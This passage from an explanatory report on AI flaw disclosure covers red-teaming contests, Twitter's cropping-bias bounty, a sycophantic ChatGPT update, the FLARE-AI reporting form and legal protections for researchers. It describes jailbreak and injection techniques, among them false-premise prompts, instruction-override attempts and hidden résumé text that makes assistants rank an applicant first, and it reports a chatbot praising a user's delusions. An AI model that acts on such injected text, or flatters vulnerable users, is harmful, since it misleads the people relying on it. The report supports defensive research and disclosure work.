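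Each stricter rule annoyed one security engineer, who kept talking to the judges and learned to show a pattern of failures. The engineer earned $2,350, almost a third of the total paid, including a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work. McGregor and colleagues believe the early $50 payments kept the engineer going. They recommend that developers give small rewards for single examples and large ones for systematic evidence.

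Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), realized after talking with an organizer that the target was the model card more than the model, according to CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*. The card did not mention legal advice. Shea-Blymyer posed as a lawyer and asked OLMo to summarize laws that do not exist, such as a Nevada bill on "AI Sanitation" in food trucks, and OLMo supplied the details. The judges wanted 20 different prompts instead of the first eight. The expanded report won the prize for best single submission, and the Allen Institute added a warning about professional advice to the card.

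Whether the warning counts as a fix is debatable. McGregor and colleagues argue that it substantially reduces the chance that responsible users will repeat two known incidents, in which lawyers filed court papers citing cases that ChatGPT and Google's Bard had invented. They offer no measurement, and the claim seems optimistic. A warning in the model card may stop a company from building a legal product on OLMo, but a lawyer who uses such a product will probably never read the card. The warning also would not have stopped OLMo from inventing statutes. The Allen Institute had already ruled out legal advice in a separate document that it did not give the participants, so part of the flaw was a mismatch between two of its documents.

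The judges also found a mistake in the setup, but only while processing the reports. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, the system asked OLMo again with added instructions to refuse, instead of blocking the answer. This made jailbreaks easier. The participants could not see how the two models worked together. McGregor and colleagues concluded that documentation should describe the performance of the whole system, since that is what people use.

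Few reports met the higher standard. At $500 each, the $7,400 in prize money would pay for at most 14 reports, or 7 percent of the 200, and the true number is lower because the total includes the small payments and the bonus. The changes to the card were only the first step. McGregor and colleagues predicted, but did not demonstrate, that the reports would improve later versions of OLMo and WildGuard.

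Judging the reports was the bottleneck. McGregor and colleagues compare each one to a small scientific paper that needs peer review, and they handled the load by rejecting most reports at a quick first check. Some decisions depended on facts the judges did not have, such as why a user wanted the information. Others depended on whether a country's laws and customs permitted the material, and lawyers happened to be available to help. The team suspected that it could judge all the reports partly because hackers have similar interests, and warned that the general public would send more varied ones.

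McGregor and colleagues advise companies to publish examples of good reports, create a reputation system for reporters, and legally protect people who test models without an invitation. Developers now mostly claim that a model is general and rule out particular uses after something goes wrong, as happened with legal advice. Developers could instead list what a model is suitable for and treat every other use as unsupported. McGregor and colleagues think a combination of the two approaches is probably best.

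### The larger event in 2023

A year earlier, AI Village had helped run a bigger contest with the nonprofits SeedAI and Humane Intelligence. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* and IT Pro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found* give most of the figures for that contest.

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 2,244 | 495 |
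| Models | Eight, including ones from OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic | OLMo with its filter |
| Who chose what to test | Humane Intelligence, with the companies, the White House and civil society groups | The participants |
| Evidence needed | One conversation | A pattern across many prompts, for the main prize |
| Submissions | 2,702 | 200 |
| Prizes | Three graphics processors worth about $4,500 each | $7,400 in bounties |

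Participants in 2023 had 50 minutes to attempt 21 preset tasks, such as getting a chatbot to do a sum wrong or reveal a hidden credit card number. They could choose their own methods, but the tasks determined what counted as a failure.

Judges accepted 76 percent of the submissions on faulty math, 61 percent on invented geography and 45 percent on legal misinformation, but only 20 percent of attempts to make a chatbot excuse human rights violations. People submitted only the conversations they thought had worked, so these figures don't show how often chatbots fail, though the differences between tasks are still informative. The well-known trick of telling a model to ignore its instructions failed in all 580 attempts, while questions with a false premise often succeeded. For example, when someone asked about the effects of Qatar being the world's biggest iron producer, a chatbot described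 the country's large reserves of ore.

Anyone can ask such a question by accident. The organizers' report, excerpted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), pointed out that people naturally share preferences and personal details with a chatbot, which can lead it to tell them what they want to hear. Ordinary users are therefore well placed to find this kind of flaw, but also likely to be misled by it.

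The 2023 event was better at bringing in newcomers but worse at getting anything fixed. Participants included 220 community college students and others from groups that technology companies rarely consult, and more than 60 Black and Brown residents of Greenwood, a historic Black district in Tulsa. The published data do not identify which company's model gave each answer, and some companies supplied research models with little safety training while others supplied complete products with filters. Outsiders therefore cannot use the data to check whether a company corrected what participants found. CSET called the more rigorous 2024 event a step in the right direction in *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024), but noted that judges had to work through the whole weekend to read the reports by hand.

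### Twitter's cropped photographs

Users often test a system uninvited because it has affected them. From January 2018, Twitter cropped photos automatically with a saliency algorithm, which predicts where people will look first. On September 18, 2020, Colin Madland, a white PhD student, posted that the algorithm kept favoring Madland's face over a Black colleague's, according to Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes* (2021). Over the weekend, thousands of people shared the thread, and many ran their own tests with pairs of faces.

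Twitter had tested its image-cropping algorithm for bias before launch and found none. In these tests, described in *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020), the company put two faces from different groups in one image, recorded which one the algorithm chose, and repeated this 200 times for each pair of groups. After the complaints, it ran a larger analysis. *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) reported a 4 percent departure from equal treatment in favor of white people over Black people, 7 percent in favor of white women over Black women, and 8 percent in favor of women over men.

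The first test was probably too small. If the algorithm picks the white face 54 times in 100, a test with 200 pairs has only about a one-in-five chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Twitter's experts tested for the right problem but took a weak result as reassurance.

Some users wrongly complained that the algorithm cropped pictures of women to their chests or legs. Twitter checked 100 images each of men and women and found that the algorithm cropped about three in each hundred away from the head, usually to something like the number on a sports jersey. Striking examples spread widely whether or not they are typical, and the OLMo judges had the same problem with single jailbreaks.

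In March 2021 Twitter began testing a display that showed standard photos in full, and in May it released this to everyone on its mobile apps. The company concluded that people should decide how to crop their own pictures. This fixed the problem more completely than any adjustment to the algorithm could have, but it took eight months.

Twitter then invited people to look for more problems. Rumman Chowdhury, who later led the task design for the 2023 DEF CON event, ran the Twitter team that organized the first bounty for algorithmic bias. From July 30 to August 6, 2021, anyone could examine the cropping code and compete for prizes of $500 to $3,500. About 32 entries arrived, most in the final hours.

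The winner, Bogdan Kulynych, found that the algorithm preferred young, slim and light-skinned faces. Others showed that it rarely chose people with white hair or in wheelchairs, and that it favored English text over Arabic script. Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge* acknowledged that entrants had found effects on groups the company's own work had not covered, including veterans and religious groups, and that some successful entrants had no expertise in machine learning.

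The scoring gave extra points for harms that affected more people. Sasha Costanza-Chock of the Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group, objected because small groups sometimes suffer the worst harm. The rule gave researchers less reason to study trans people, a group that includes Costanza-Chock. The judges also found that some important findings scored too low to win, so they added honorable mentions.

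The bounty changed little in the product because Twitter had already removed most of the cropping. It mainly served to warn others who relied on similar algorithms or the same eye-tracking data. Twitter also promised to use the scoring rubric in its own risk reviews. In November 2022, within a week of Elon Musk's takeover, the company laid off the whole team, as VentureBeat's *Why Meta and Twitter's AI and ML layoffs matter* and Amnesty International USA (2022) reported. A year earlier, Kayser-Bril had argued in *Twitter's algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward* that the program mostly revealed how powerless regulators were. The layoffs support that view, since nothing obliged Twitter to keep the program.

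### The flattering update to ChatGPT

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on Friday, April 25, 2025. Users complained almost at once that the model flattered them. VentureBeat's *Ex-OpenAI CEO and power users sound alarm over AI sycophancy* (2025) describes the model praising a test message from someone who claimed to have stopped taking medication and left their family over radio signals coming through the walls. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

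Users had contributed to the problem. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believed this and other changes had weakened the signal that limited flattery. A small group of users also tried the model before release and liked it. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but the company trusted the user data over the testers' judgment and later called this "the wrong call".

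The accounts differ on how clear the experts' warning was. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged flattery in hands-on testing. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed employees who said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up an internal channel to discuss this problem. If the employees are right, OpenAI learned little from the public complaints that its staff had not already noticed, but the complaints made the problem harder to ignore.

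Many of the complaints came from unusually influential people, including Emmett Shear, who had briefly been OpenAI's chief executive, and Clement Delangue, the head of the AI company Hugging Face. Others mistook the flaw for a discovery. In March, some people had written to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about incredible conversations with a chatbot that understood them as no person ever had.

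The restored version dated from late March, and Altman had called the "last couple of" updates too flattering. GPT-5, a less validating model, replaced it in August. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT in 2025. Nine went to the hospital and three died. Their reporting does not establish how many of these crises the flattery caused. Still, the worst of the apparent harm fell on people who were unlikely to report the chatbot, and OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress.

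OpenAI promised to test for flattery before each release, let behavior problems block a launch even when user data looked good, and add a trial phase that users could join. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also wrote that it was exploring ways to bring "broader, democratic feedback" into the chatbot's default behavior. Its published account of the thumbs-up signal also helped other developers, who could check their own training for the same mistake. OpenAI made all the decisions, as Anthropic did in its jailbreak contests.

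Twitter's repair took eight months and OpenAI's first one took about four days from release, but neither case is good evidence of how often complaints lead to change. People remember these cases because the companies responded. Nobody counts the complaints that companies ignore, so the OLMo event is unusual in having even a rough total of complaints from which to calculate a rate.

### What users notice, and what they miss

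Researchers call what Twitter's users did "everyday algorithm auditing." *Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021) argues from case studies that users find harms that formal audits miss because they know their own lives and contexts and decide for themselves what to test. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) also observes that expert audits often miss serious problems that users spot quickly after release. The argument is persuasive for bias and bad advice, but case studies of successful complaints cannot show how many flaws users overlook.

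*Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) reports less encouraging results from business users who reviewed data analyses written by an AI system. They found many flaws, about two fifths of which required neither technical nor subject knowledge to spot. But they caught no flaw consistently, and every user missed some safety-critical ones. They noticed faulty logic more often than missing steps, and several were satisfied with answers that contained errors. Most users could not be expected to find a null byte in a network filter, like the one in Claude Code.

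Some researchers are building tools to help users investigate. *WeAudit* (2025) presents a system for user auditors and evaluates it with users and industry practitioners. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) uses AI agents to suggest prompts, point out possible failures and draft the report. Another agent combines many people's findings for the company's staff. That could relieve the kind of overload the OLMo judges faced, though staff would still choose which findings to act on.

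### Who helps design the safeguards

Users can also contribute before a product exists. In participatory threat modeling, the people at risk describe what they fear, what they already do about it and what protection they want, so engineers don't have to guess. *Create an environment that protects women, rather than selling anxiety!* (2026) used this method with young Chinese women who live alone. It acknowledges that asking people about threats can make them think of threats they hadn't considered. A researcher interviewed for *Human-Centered Threat Modeling in Practice* (2025) admitted that experts who pick a project often choose the threats for users and forget that users may rank them differently.

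*Families' Vision of Generative AI Agents for Household Safety* (2025) comes closest to co-design of an AI system's safeguards. Parents and children separately rated how comfortable they were sharing data with an agent and with one another, then spent 25 minutes negotiating rules for the whole family. An outside tester can show that an agent leaks a child's messages to a stranger, but it is up to the family whether the agent should show them to a parent.

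Most recent co-design studies of AI assistants are small and focus more on needs or values than on security. *Co-Designing AI For Mental Health Support With Young Adults of Color (YOC)* (2026) worked with 13 people aged 18 to 24, who sketched and storyboarded chatbots over two days. *Three Lessons from Citizen-Centric Participatory AI Design* (2026) draws on workshops of 8, 6 and 43 people. The two smaller workshops included members of the public such as students, priests and retirees, while the largest was aimed at officials, industry and other organized interests. Workshops of this size can reveal a concern designers had not thought of, but they can't show how common it is. There is very little evidence that users' designs make AI systems safer than experts' designs do.

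Ordinary users rarely help set priorities for AI security. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) reports on a three-day exercise with 30 experts from universities, industry and government in Canada, China, the EU, the UK and the US. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) had 14 unpaid experts score security projects by importance. They came from industry, government and civil society, but the organizers chose them for their professional experience. Even the range of specialists is narrow. None of the 22 red teamers interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) had worked with experts outside computer science on red teaming.

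The organizers of the OLMo event tried to widen the range of concerns. AI Village's *Strategies for GRT2 Participants* suggested looking for groups that existing tests overlook, such as the Māori. But only people who could get to Las Vegas could take part, and on the second day the organizers required submissions in English because the judges had trouble grading languages such as Japanese and Korean. McGregor and colleagues recommend that a developer who cannot judge reports about some use of a model should consider prohibiting that use. By that principle, a developer without Korean-speaking judges should at least warn Korean speakers that it cannot assess the flaws they find.

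## FLARE-AI: one report for many recipients

The OLMo judges dealt with one developer's model, but many AI flaws affect several companies at once, and the finder usually has to contact each company separately. FLARE-AI is an open-source website where the finder fills in one form and can send the resulting report to every company, coordinator and database concerned. A group of researchers released it as a demonstration on July 1, 2026. It grew out of an earlier proposal that focused more on judging reports than on delivering them.

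### From a panel of judges to a form

Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) set out the process that the OLMo event then tried, with the model card as the standard, in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*. Like the OLMo judges, they gave little weight to single errors. One email that slips past a spam filter is of little use to the vendor as evidence, but a method for getting any email past it is valuable. Someone therefore has to decide when a set of bad outputs amounts to a flaw.

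Cattell and colleagues propose that a finder whose report the vendor rejects can appeal to an independent panel, which may examine the vendor's confidential data. When a software vendor rejects a report, the finder can only go public and hope for support. This works badly for models, because a finder can pick misleading examples and a vendor can dismiss good evidence on statistical grounds that nobody else can check. Under the scheme, the vendor also keeps the examples from accepted reports and reruns them periodically, because a problem fixed in one version may return in the next.

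Vendors write the model cards, so a vendor could avoid most reports by promising very little. Cattell and colleagues contrasted Meta's extensive card for Llama 2 with Mistral's sparse card for a base model. They proposed a "common use" clause: once a set share of users relies on a model for some purpose, flaws in that use become reportable, whatever the card says. Such a clause could have covered the legal advice that OLMo's card did not mention. They did not specify the share, however, and for a hosted chatbot only the vendor can measure it.

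*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), a paper with 34 authors, addressed how to get flaw reports to the people who can fix them. Longpre and Appel summarize the problem in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, writing that many researchers report nothing and others tell only one developer. The paper proposed a standard flaw report, bounties for safety flaws as well as security ones, legal protection for researchers, and a Disclosure Coordination Center. The center would send each report to everyone who would help fix the flaw, including data suppliers, developers, hosting services, app makers and government agencies. It would also decide how long sensitive flaws stay secret and handle requests to extend that period. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) took up the idea and described a subscription system in which Meta might sign up for every report tagged "Llama 3.3".

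FLARE-AI provides a standard report and routes it to recipients. It has no appeals panel and no center to set dates, so the companies and coordinators that receive the reports decide appeals and set dates themselves.

### Twelve places to report a flaw

Before settling on a design, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems. Four belonged to AI developers (two to OpenAI and one each to Anthropic and Google). The others included those of coordinators such as CERT/CC, as well as public databases of AI incidents.

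Only 3 of the 12 allowed anonymous reports. Nine had a route to public disclosure, and 8 had some process for coordinating with other organizations. The 8 included the security programs of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, so the count overstates how common coordination is. The team found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same weakness.

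The forms ranged from 7 fields on OpenAI's security form to 53 on one run by MITRE, a nonprofit that manages the CVE catalogue. Long forms can speed up triage but discourage people from reporting. Many forms also didn't ask for details that developers need. Claude, for example, comes in several versions and modes, and people reach it through Anthropic's website, its programming interface or other companies' products. Engineers need to know which combination the finder used to reproduce a flaw, but most forms had a dedicated field only for the model's name. Only the forms from CERT/CC and Google asked whether the finder had already made the flaw public. Recipients consider this critical when deciding what to handle first.

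The survey produced a list of five design problems, and FLARE-AI has a response to each.

| Problem | Example from the survey | FLARE-AI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Finders don't know where to report | Many AI researchers were unaware of OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels | A directory of 15 reporting systems |
| It is unclear what each system accepts | Google's bounty program covers three of its four categories of prompt attack | One form for every kind of flaw and incident |
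| Forms ask for too much or too little | 7 to 53 fields | Six required fields and up to 30 in all |
| Reports rarely travel beyond the first recipient | No common format that software can read | One standard file for many recipients |
| Finders get little guidance on material that is illegal to possess | Only the AI Incident Database's form included any | A screening question and a referral |

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were the only developers in the survey, and they probably have better channels than most. A separate study by Piao, Li and Woods, which Longpre and colleagues cite, found that many AI vendors have no clearly defined channel.

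### One flaw in three companies' assistants

A recruiter discovers that invisible white text in a résumé can make an AI assistant rank that applicant first. The recruiter tries 50 doctored résumés on assistants from three imaginary companies. The trick works 34 times on Alder's assistant, 21 times on Birch's and 6 times on Cobalt's.

FLARE-AI's form first asks whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The recruiter answers no, yes and no. The first two answers determine the type of report, which here is a vulnerability. If an applicant had already got a job this way, it would be a security incident. A flaw that nobody could exploit on purpose would be a hazard, or an incident if it had already caused harm. The form then shows only the questions that suit the type.

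The six required items are the reporter, the system, the kind of flaw, a description of the flaw, its effects and the time. The paper is inconsistent about the reporter, because it lists an identifier as required but describes contact details as optional.

The recruiter can add other details, including session numbers that let the companies find the conversations in their logs, the steps to repeat the test, and sample résumés. The site also displays the companies' policies so that the recruiter can point to any that the assistants broke. The success rates matter most for Cobalt. Its rate is 6 in 50, so an engineer who tries five doctored résumés has a 53 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong and might close the report.

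The site turns the answers into a file with a standard label on each piece of information, so a company's software can sort the report without anyone retyping it. Because recipients use different categories, FLARE-AI can convert the file for CERT/CC, the CVE system or the AI Vulnerability Database.

In the last step, the site suggests recipients based on the report, which here would be the three developers and a coordinator. The recruiter can add or remove names, and might leave out the public databases until the companies have fixed the flaw. For now, most of this delivery exists only in the design. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) explains that the demonstration delivers reports only to a few organizations that have agreed to receive them. For other recipients, it produces the file and a list of addressees, and the recruiter has to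 send the file.

The paper's sample report shows how much depends on the reporter. It describes the model-extraction attack by Carlini's team and marks real harm as having occurred, although the team saw no immediate practical consequence. It names one OpenAI model as the affected system and lists OpenAI and a general flaw database as recipients, although the attack also worked on Google's PaLM-2. The sample only illustrates the format, but if the recruiter had never tested Cobalt's assistant, Cobalt would not be on the suggested list.

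### Why the site keeps no copy

By default, people can create and download a report without giving their identity or leaving a copy on FLARE-AI's server. Longpre and colleagues wanted reporters to control who sees a flaw, and they recognized that a central collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers. This default avoids the theft risk that a jailbreak clearinghouse would face.

Because the site does not store reports, nobody can use it to see, for example, that 40 people have reported the same flaw or that Birch has not replied for two months. Knight (2026), in *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly*, an article for WIRED, compares FLARE-AI to Downdetector, a site that compiles users' reports of service outages, but FLARE-AI cannot compile reports it does not store. The FLARE-AI paper also describes interfaces through which recipients could retrieve reports and send back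 status updates. These would require someone to keep records, so the team may have to give up some of the protection that comes from not storing reports once full routing begins.

Child sexual abuse material needs separate handling because possessing it can be a crime whatever the purpose. A researcher may break the law by saving such output from an image generator as evidence or attaching it to a report. If a reporter answers yes to the third question, the form stops and directs them to the appropriate authorities. The team first attached these warnings only to the category "sexualization". It extended them to harms to children and to human rights after experts pointed out that reporters might choose those categories instead.

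Child-safety organizations had recommended that the evidence go to a body such as the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the US, and that FLARE-AI accept a separate report identifying the model but containing no illegal material. The published design instead blocks these reports entirely. This is safer for reporters, but the developer of the image generator will have to learn of the problem from the authorities instead of FLARE-AI.

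### Bargaining over the form

Between June and August 2025, the team showed early versions to 49 experts, who commented on the questions, the wording and the delivery of reports. Security researchers wanted a short form because a long one would put people off, while companies and coordinators wanted detail because they would have to reproduce the problem. The team settled on a small set of required questions, with others that appear only when relevant.

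Many of the other changes concern wording. The form had asked about "policy violations", which seemed to imply that the reporter had done something wrong, so it now refers to "potential" violations. It also asks whether harm has already occurred, replacing an ambiguous question about "real-world" incidents. Academics pointed out that flattery from a chatbot may do little harm to one person but a lot across a whole population, so reporters now rate individual and population-wide harm separately. Reporters can also answer "unknown" when they can't identify the model. A new field asks for the reporter's country, which developers need to comply with laws such as the EU's Digital Services Act.

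These changes show that participants helped design the form, though the range of participants was narrow. Academics were the largest group, with 14 people, while nine people came from AI developers. Going by the affiliations in the paper, 23 of the 49 participants came from organizations where at least one of the paper's authors also works. No category consists of ordinary chatbot users, although the form is meant for them too. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that most participants came from North American and European organizations, and no Chinese AI developer took part.

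The participants also had unequal power. The authors decided what to change, but a company that dislikes the result can decline reports, which makes the routing less useful for everyone, while a dissatisfied security researcher can only go back to writing emails.

### Would more flaws get fixed?

Nobody has measured whether FLARE-AI increases the number of reports or speeds up repairs, and Longpre and colleagues list this as future work. So far they have only feedback from security researchers who tried the form. Such feedback is useful for finding confusing questions, but it cannot show whether people who don't report now would start.

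Filing with all 11 surveyed systems that are open to the public would mean completing at least 100 required fields, compared with six on FLARE-AI. Few people would file with all 11, though. The security forms of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have only 17 or 18 required fields in total, so someone reporting a flaw in all three companies' models would save much less typing. FLARE-AI would probably save them more effort by sparing them from finding the forms and working out what each company accepts.

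Easier reporting also creates work for recipients, because each one has to triage its own copy. If 1,000 people each send a report to five organizations, those organizations have 5,000 reports to check. If only one report in ten is valid, a center that checked each report once and forwarded the valid ones would cut the total to 1,500 checks. FLARE-AI has no such center, which makes it cheaper to run but leaves recipients with more work.

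Rumman Chowdhury, who ran Twitter's bias bounty, warned in Knight's article that such schemes can attract a flood of reports, many of them not serious. Open-source projects already face a flood of good reports. Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* reports that OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, went from about nine security messages a month to about 70. During the consultation, security researchers suggested software that would recognize near-identical reports. The paper's list of major changes does not include this software, and FLARE-AI keeps no reports to compare new ones with.

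Small developers may have the most trouble. A large company can connect its systems to the standard file and sort reports automatically, whereas a company of five people would probably read them as emails. Longpre and colleagues recognize this disadvantage and the possibility that people will abuse the delivery system. A competitor could, for example, send false reports about a rival to several government agencies at once. Sending a genuine report to many recipients before a fix exists also increases the chance of a leak.

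FLARE-AI also has no process for resolving disagreements between recipients. Alder might block hidden text within two weeks, while Birch insists that customers should clean their own files and Cobalt never answers. The recruiter can state a publication date in the report, but nobody at FLARE-AI negotiates it or decides whether Birch is right. The 2024 proposal included a panel for disputes like the one with Birch, and the 2025 proposal included a center to settle publication dates.

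CERT/CC could take over some of this work. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, FLARE-AI now connects to VINCE, CERT/CC's platform for coordinating software vulnerabilities. CERT/CC staff and an AI security team at the university will review incoming reports and, where warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. Lauren McIlvenny, who leads the AI team and advised the project, pointed out that a reporter who spots a problem in one model usually doesn't check whether other vendors have it. Staff who do check could find that Cobalt was affected even if the recruiter had not.

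This is the most useful adoption so far, because it adds people who can judge a report and follow up on it. It suits the résumé trick, which resembles an ordinary security flaw, better than it suits a chatbot that flatters people in distress. The chatbot's behavior has no natural place in the CVE system, and companies disagree about whether it is a flaw. Chowdhury also told Knight that reporting schemes need the backing of credible, authoritative organizations. A bill before Congress would provide some of that backing by having a federal agency set up a voluntary reporting program and a national database, according to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*.

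### What rival labs already share

The largest American developers have their own private channel for sharing information. In March 2025 every member of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body through which companies can exchange jailbreaks, signed a voluntary information-sharing agreement (Frontier Model Forum, *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, 2025). The members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The agreement covers weaknesses in models, attempts to break into or manipulate them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

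The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* (2026) reports that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, and that this has helped them improve their safeguards. It does not give the number of reports or an example of a flaw that one company fixed because another had warned it. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (November 2025) described the agreement as narrowly limited to national security and public safety, and found the details of its use unclear. The recruiter's discovery would probably fall outside those limits. The Forum plans to try sharing with other AI companies, but outside researchers still have no part in the exchange.

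The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) treats the three activities in its title as separate tools and warns that combining them can produce systems too broad to act on. FLARE-AI accepts all kinds of reports and sorts them afterwards. This is easier for finders, who may not know the difference between a hazard and a vulnerability, but the sorting depends on them answering the opening questions correctly.

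Companies have another reason to cooperate when outsiders copy their models. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began using the Forum to detect rivals that train new models on their models' outputs, according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. All three lose money from this copying. They have less commercial reason to warn a competitor about a jailbreak, because the warning helps the competitor fix its product.

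A shared measure of severity might make those warnings easier to act on. The Forum has published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks and is accepting comments until December 21, 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the draft covers much the same four factors as the scale Anthropic drew up with other companies after the Fable 5 shutdown. Graders compare a jailbreak with the tools available at the time, so one that rates highly in 2026 might score zero in 2028. The Forum advises against relying on the draft yet.

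Sharing information does not guarantee that a company will use it. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a test that combined more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques and ran 1,500 attacks on each of four models. The test found 448 universal jailbreaks for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and 249 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Finding one cost about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, also campaigns for a jailbreak clearinghouse, but these results are not straightforward evidence for one. SpaceXAI is not a member of the Forum, but Google helped found it, and both companies could have read about the techniques in public sources. Google would have gained little from a FLARE-AI report describing a technique that was already published.

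## Legal protection for researchers and reporting duties for developers

FLARE-AI can suggest where to send a report, but it cannot stop a company from suing the person who found the flaw or make a company disclose a flaw it already knows about. Some laws protect people who look for flaws in good faith, and others require developers to report the flaws they know about.

### What a researcher still risks in the United States

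A graduate student wants to measure how often a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice and writes a script that sends it 20,000 questions from an ordinary paid account, but the company's terms of service forbid automated data collection. Longpre and Appel warn that companies can read such clauses, and similar bans on reverse engineering, broadly enough to deter people from looking for flaws.

The main US criminal law affecting security researchers is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which prohibits accessing a computer without authorization. Researchers long feared that breaking a website's terms might violate it. The Supreme Court narrowed the law in 2021 in *Van Buren v. United States*, ruling that a police officer who looked up a license plate for money had not violated it because he was entitled to use the database.

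In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Act. To qualify, a researcher must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, work in a way designed to avoid harming anyone, and use the results mainly to make that kind of product, or its users, safer. Looking for flaws in order to extort the owner does not qualify.

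This policy removed much of the criminal risk for someone like the researcher who reported the bug in Tintype. But it is an instruction to federal prosecutors, and a later administration can withdraw it. It does not bind state prosecutors, and a company can still sue under the same Act or for breach of contract. It also may not protect the student, because it covers security flaws and bad medical advice may not be one. Cohen and Sherrets write in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure* that HackerOne has urged the department to extend the protection to AI research.

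Researchers also risk liability under Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which prohibits getting around technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions, and security research already has one. In October 2024 the Librarian refused a new exemption for people who test generative AI for bias and other harmful behavior, although the Justice Department's computer crime section had supported the idea.

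The Librarian followed the advice of the head of the Copyright Office, who agreed that the research mattered but was not persuaded that section 1201 hindered it. The obstacles supporters described, such as suspended accounts and restrictive terms, came from the companies' control over their own services. This reasoning is mildly reassuring because it suggests that typing a jailbreak into a chatbot usually doesn't break a technical lock. It also means the exemption would not have restored anyone's account. The next decision is due in 2027.

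### Promises that companies write themselves

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, proposed that AI companies make two promises. Under a legal safe harbor, a company would not sue over good-faith research that followed its disclosure rules. Under a technical safe harbor, it would not suspend the researcher's account for that work.

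The second promise is harder to keep because a company's monitoring system can receive the same prompts from researchers and criminals, and criminals can claim to be researchers. Under the proposal, independent bodies such as universities would vet researchers, or suspended users would get a proper appeal.

Researchers are more likely to have their accounts suspended than to be prosecuted. Suspension can end a project, and it prevents the researcher from checking whether the company's fix works. Midjourney banned the illustrator Reid Southen, who had shown that its image generator would reproduce frames from well-known films. In September 2024 OpenAI emailed users who asked its o1 model about its hidden reasoning and threatened to cut off their access. Ars Technica reported that one recipient was Marco Figueroa, who managed Mozilla's bug bounties for generative AI.

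The 34-author paper of 2025 includes draft legal wording that companies could adopt. As Longpre and Appel summarize it, a company would commit not to take legal action if there is no evidence that the researcher broke its rules of engagement for testers. A researcher accused of bad faith would not have to prove good intentions, because the company would first need evidence of a broken rule. But the company would still write the rules, and if it limited testing to 100 prompts a day, the student's study would break them.

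In January 2026, HackerOne published the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard commitment that its customers can adopt. A company that adopts it treats good-faith AI research as authorized, agrees not to sue, waives conflicting terms of service, and supports the researcher if a third party brings a claim. The commitment covers only systems that the company owns or controls, because a company cannot authorize access to someone else's computer.

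### European laws that protect finders

A statute binds prosecutors, unlike a company's promise. Since 2023, Belgian law has protected people who report vulnerabilities if they act without intent to harm, do no more than necessary, promptly inform the affected organization and the national cybersecurity center, and do not publish without the center's consent. Finders who accept this protection can no longer threaten to publish on their own, and Schneier considered that threat the reason vendors fix bugs at all.

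Portugal changed its cybercrime law in December 2025 to protect security researchers who meet certain conditions. They must report vulnerabilities at once, avoid methods such as phishing and denial-of-service attacks, and take no payment beyond their normal professional earnings. Within ten days of the fix, they must also delete any data they obtained. Germany's justice ministry drafted a similar protection in November 2024, but the governing coalition collapsed that month, before parliament could pass it.

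These laws help people who enter computer systems, and the student never entered one. They don't give anyone a right to an account, so a company could still ban the student for running the script.

### Cathedral's entry into Anthropic's systems

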